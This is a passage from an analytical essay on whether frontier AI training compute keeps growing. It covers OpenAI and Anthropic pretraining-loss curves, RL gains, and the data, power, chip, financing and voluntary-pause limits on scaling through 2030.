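The measurement could be part of the reason. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. It also tested only on code, which developers now emphasise more in training, so the models may have improved faster at code than at other text.

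Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* makes the last worry less serious. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with public weights on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, and found that the three measures moved closely together. That result may not hold for OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the company can run the same check on them.

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published with the compute disclosure, shows a much weaker acceleration. According to values given by 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April and roughly twice the earlier rate. Without the unreleased models, the acceleration is even smaller. Anthropic used different test data, so only changes in loss,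 not its levels, are comparable across companies.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

Larger training runs can't account for much of the fall in loss, though that explanation would most help the case for compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and a loss of 0.876. If GPT-4's loss was close to GPT-4o's 0.904, then ten times as much compute lowered loss by about 0.03. Astra's total of nearly 1e27 FLOP is only about five times GPT-4.5's pretraining compute, which at the same rate would lower loss by another 0.02. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.115 below GPT-4.5's. To get all of that from compute, OpenAI would have needed more than 10,000 times as much as it used for GPT-4.5. This calculation is crude, since GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient run and GPT-6.2 Astra may have used more compute than the original GPT-6 Astra, but neither correction is likely to close so large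 a gap.

Better algorithms and data must then account for most of the gains. Anthropic's low compute figures support this, and Nesov estimates that methods new in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient. Raschka expects some of the gains to come from unglamorous decisions, such as how much code to put in the training data. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a comparable burst of improvements in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the research.

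gw has a mundane explanation for why the improvements arrived all at once. OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, and when it succeeded around March 2026, with a model code-named Spud, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use the computing capacity it had built in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. The dates fit METR's bend, and the five or six months from Spud to GPT-6.2 Astra leave time for one or more further runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

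The contrast with Anthropic supports gw. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, and METR thinks this may explain part of the difference between the two accelerations. If the whole break came from a backlog, the average over both periods is the best guide to OpenAI's underlying pace. On METR's fitted lines, that average is about 0.05 a year, twice the old rate and a third of the new one. The next few models should help settle the matter, because the faster pace won't last if it came from a backlog.

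### Gains that loss leaves out

Developers measure pretraining loss before RL begins, so it misses whatever RL adds. Kaplan makes the point by setting loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
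| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

(Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one, so scores from the two companies are not strictly comparable.)

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. A limit on pretraining loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that Kaplan also worries such a limit would give companies an incentive to push harder on RL, which has its own alignment risks.

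Ivanov estimated how much progress pretraining loss doesn't capture by fitting a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About half of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

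Improvement in capability scores also sped up at a different time from improvement in loss. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That acceleration began while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI says that it can't separate the causes, because developers expanded RL, let models write long chains of reasoning and gave them more compute when answering, all within the same few months. One of its four measures, built from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

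When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change in trend. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested a reason on December 5. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in that skill up to 2025 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, their scores could rise steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

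### Whether more compute still helps

The pretraining plateau that people described in late 2024 was real at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads the company's curve as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. But GPT-4.5, the one model that OpenAI had scaled up substantially, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher without the RL that produced o1. The plateau came mostly from OpenAI not scaling up, whether by failure or by choice, so it is weak evidence of what more compute would have done.

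RL provides similar evidence. With ten times o1's training compute, o3 scored 6.5 points higher at nearly the same loss. Four months of other improvements must account for some of the gain, but in both cases the model with more compute was clearly better, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that extra compute has stopped helping.

How much extra training compute helps is less clear, which supports part of the sceptics' case. The fall in loss in 2026 was too large for extra compute to explain, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs that were small compared with the trend. Both facts show that AI kept improving, but they point to algorithms and data more than the size of the final run. OpenAI and Anthropic plotted loss against time, which doesn't separate these causes. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, but neither company has published such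 a plot.

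## Whether data, power, chips and money allow the growth to continue to 2030

In August 2024, three months after Sevilla and Roldán published their estimate, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a developer could probably train a model with about 2e29 FLOP by the end of the decade, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get 10% to 40% of the chips, or of the power spread across many sites.

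| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | (depends on network design) | 3e30 to 1e32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Latency, the most distant of the limits, matters because a model must finish each batch of training data before starting the next, so adding chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second, and left open whether companies would pay for runs this large.

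Epoch AI's report tested whether growth of 4× a year could continue. Six years at 5×, from the 5e25 FLOP of the largest models in 2024, would give about 8e29 FLOP, which is more than one site could power and close to Epoch AI's central estimate for chips (9e29). The largest runs have since fallen somewhat behind. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's total of nearly 1e27 FLOP in September 2026, a developer would need growth of about 3.4× a year to reach 2e29 at the end of 2030, and would reach about 1e30 at 5×. The report therefore supports growth of 3× to 4× a year better than it supports 5×.

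### Data

Sutskever argued that pretraining must end because there is only one internet. Whether this limits growth before 2030 depends on when developers run out of new text. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers would be training on about as much text as people have ever made public. In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest training set known at the time.

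The Chinchilla scaling laws recommend about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Since pretraining compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer with D tokens can use

compute = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

which for 500 trillion tokens is about 8e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected growth of 4× a year to reach that point in about five years.

The limit comes sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text to make them cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this overtraining at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. Using k times as much text per parameter divides the compute limit by k, so at 100 times the ratio, the whole web would support only about 8e26 FLOP, less than Astra's total. Developers could repeat the same text several times or train larger models on less text per parameter,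 though larger models would cost more to serve.

Developers could also train on images and video, which Epoch AI estimated would add about 400 trillion tokens if an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens of text. But its range for that value is 2 to 290, and nobody has established how much video helps a model to reason.

Synthetic data, which is generated by a model, works best where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics. A developer can generate many solutions and keep only the correct ones. Epoch AI guessed that generating a good dataset this way would take about as much compute as training on it, and left synthetic data out of its estimates because there was little evidence. Reinforcement learning also turns compute into training data, as long as the developer has enough suitable tasks. A shortage of text may therefore reduce how much a model gains from extra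 compute without slowing the growth of compute.

Better selection of existing text helps too. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, the improvement in data since 2019 raised scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would, and the improvement in model design and training methods raised them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

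These runs were about 100 million times smaller than Astra's, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. Small models have little capacity and benefit more from careful selection. Larger models can make use of worse text, and filtering too strictly leaves so little that they must train on the same text many times. Patel and Han also warn against undervaluing work on model design, much of which made large runs possible. They did not test synthetic data. If it helps little, they expect pretraining progress to stall, because there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text.

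OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before, so there is no sign yet that a shortage of text has stopped pretraining from improving. But the LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around 2028. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much synthetic data it uses, so outsiders can't tell how close the companies are to running out.

### Power

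According to Epoch AI, training GPT-4 drew about 19 megawatts of power, and training xAI's Grok 3 two years later drew about 110 megawatts. Nearly all of the increase came from using more chips. The power needed for a frontier training run has more than doubled each year, and Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 6 GW of power. It based this on Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 MW. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 for 72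 days, so Epoch AI assumed a run of about seven months. A run of three and a half months, which outsiders now consider typical, would need about 12 GW.

Power plants cost less than chips. Epoch AI calculated that paying for its own gas plants would have added about 20% to a developer's hardware costs in 2024, rising to 40% by 2030. Delay is a more serious problem than cost, because new transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, and new power plants had recently been waiting about five years to connect to the grid.

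So far, companies have built quickly in spite of this. Epoch AI finds that they can complete a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now close to 1 GW. If this trend continued, a 6 GW site would open in early 2029, but the trend covers little more than two years, so it is weak evidence about the next four.

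Planned data centers give a firmer idea of what is possible until 2028. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects a Google site to reach 2 million in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. A training run using all of Hyperion for three and a half months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.4e28 operations, roughly 14 times Astra's total. If Meta finished such a run in spring 2028, training compute would have grown about 5× a year since Astra and 3.6× a year since GPT-4. So power is unlikely to stop the growth before then if Meta builds on time. Epoch AI expected Hyperion to still have no working chips in December 2026.

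### Chips and the length of training runs

Epoch AI divided the growth of training compute since 2018 into three causes. Each year, developers used chips that were 1.41 times as fast, used 1.69 times as many of them, and ran them for 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips for 41% and longer runs for 33%. (The three rates multiply to about 3.7×, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because it lacks some of the figures for some models.)

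Longer runs can't contribute for much longer. If a developer wants to finish on a given date, starting earlier gives it more computing time but commits it to older chips and methods. When these improve at a combined rate g, the effective compute of a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest at T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×, so

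T = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

In a different sample, the five largest language models at any time since 2020, Epoch AI found that training runs lengthened by 1.4× a year. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027 (90% CI: August 2025 to September 2029). Once runs stopped lengthening, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster. Runs would reach the limit sooner if algorithms improved faster, because the best length for a run would be shorter. It is under six months if algorithms improve 6× a year.

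Chip supply has grown faster than Epoch AI's 2024 estimate required. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world would need about 100 million for one developer to get that many. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, and if that continues, total sales will pass 100 million in 2027.

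Growth in chip sales has slowed from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while because a developer can buy a larger share of the chips sold or use a larger share of its own chips for one run, but both shares have an upper limit.

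OpenAI shows how much room is left. It had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its total capacity grew about 4× a year. At 40% of peak speed, the chips it had at the end of 2025 could perform about 2e28 operations in a year. Astra's training took about 5% of that. If a run's compute grows by a factor r each year and the company's capacity by a smaller factor c, the run goes from a share s₀ of the total to a share s₁ in

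ln(s₁ / s₀) / ln(r / c) years.

Epoch AI estimates that AI companies currently divide their power about equally among training, experiments and serving users. If a single training run could therefore use at most a third of OpenAI's capacity, training compute growing 5× a year would reach that limit in 8.5 years with capacity still growing 4× a year, in 3.7 years at 3×, and in 2.7 years at 2.5×. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the company's capacity.

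OpenAI forecasts that its power capacity will rise from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5× a year. With better chips, its computing capacity would grow about 3.3× a year. At that rate the run would reach its limit around 2031. OpenAI may not meet its forecast, and it also needs chips for a growing number of users. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

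OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Josh You, who analyzed their capacity, estimates that together they had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, growth of 4× a year would require the whole industry to more than double its annual spending, which is already close to $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers that possible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

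Longer construction times could slow the growth before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using its results. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a very large data center takes two or three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors who want to see returns before funding the next step therefore have to wait longer each time. Epoch AI estimates that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. It still expected the compute used in training runs to keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years, because developers could use a larger share of their chips for training.

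The evidence since then is mixed. Builders have evidently shortened some of the delays. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion about two years earlier than its previous estimate of late 2029 or 2030, and OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025. But no company has yet needed a new chip factory for its own models, which would involve the longest wait, according to the essay.

### Money

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts that growth at 3.5× a year. It also estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying these two estimates gives 5.2×, close to Epoch's estimate of 5× for training compute, whereas 2.4× growth in spending would support only about 3.6×. The two newer estimates may not cover the same years, so this is only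 a rough check.

If training costs grow 3.5× a year, a $1 billion run in 2026 would be followed by a $150 billion run in 2030. At 2.4× a year, the 2030 run would cost $33 billion.

AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to make even a $150 billion training run conceivable. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it doubled every year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2030, and the run would cost 9% of it. If it grew 50% a year, the run would cost 28%, which would be hard to justify alongside the cost of serving users. You and Bye don't know which growth rate to expect, but they suggest that the surge may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for wide use, in which case it could fade as ChatGPT's surge did.

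Developers also don't have to pay for the chips upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that funds data centers and chips for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the project. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but demanded 8.5% on the unprotected part, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. Epoch AI concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

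That conclusion dates from August 2026, and investors have become more nervous since. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Later that month, the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Anthropic's deal has some of these features, since Broadcom and Google benefit from the use of the equipment and buildings whose payments they guarantee. If Anthropic couldn't pay, its suppliers would lose both a customer and the money they had guaranteed.

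In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to fund further growth by borrowing, drawing on reserves or issuing new shares. Falling share prices don't stop projects that are already financed, so a loss of confidence in late 2026 would mostly affect data centers due to open in 2028 or later. Money could become scarce faster than data, power or chips, because lenders can change their minds within weeks.

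### Slowing by choice

Developers may also decide to train more slowly than they could. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists regulation, changes in investor sentiment and supply shortages among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

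Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage of Amodei's essay in which he gives two main reasons for the delay, better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment, and says that no incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, but that Amodei considers a complete halt to AI progress neither feasible nor desirable.

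A single delay of six weeks hardly affects the trend. At 5× a year, training compute grows about 20% in that time, and Anthropic could make up the difference by using more chips once the run starts. Repeated delays would matter more. If every developer released one generation a year and added six weeks to each, growth would fall from 5× a year to about 4.2×, still faster than the 3.6× if training runs stopped getting longer.
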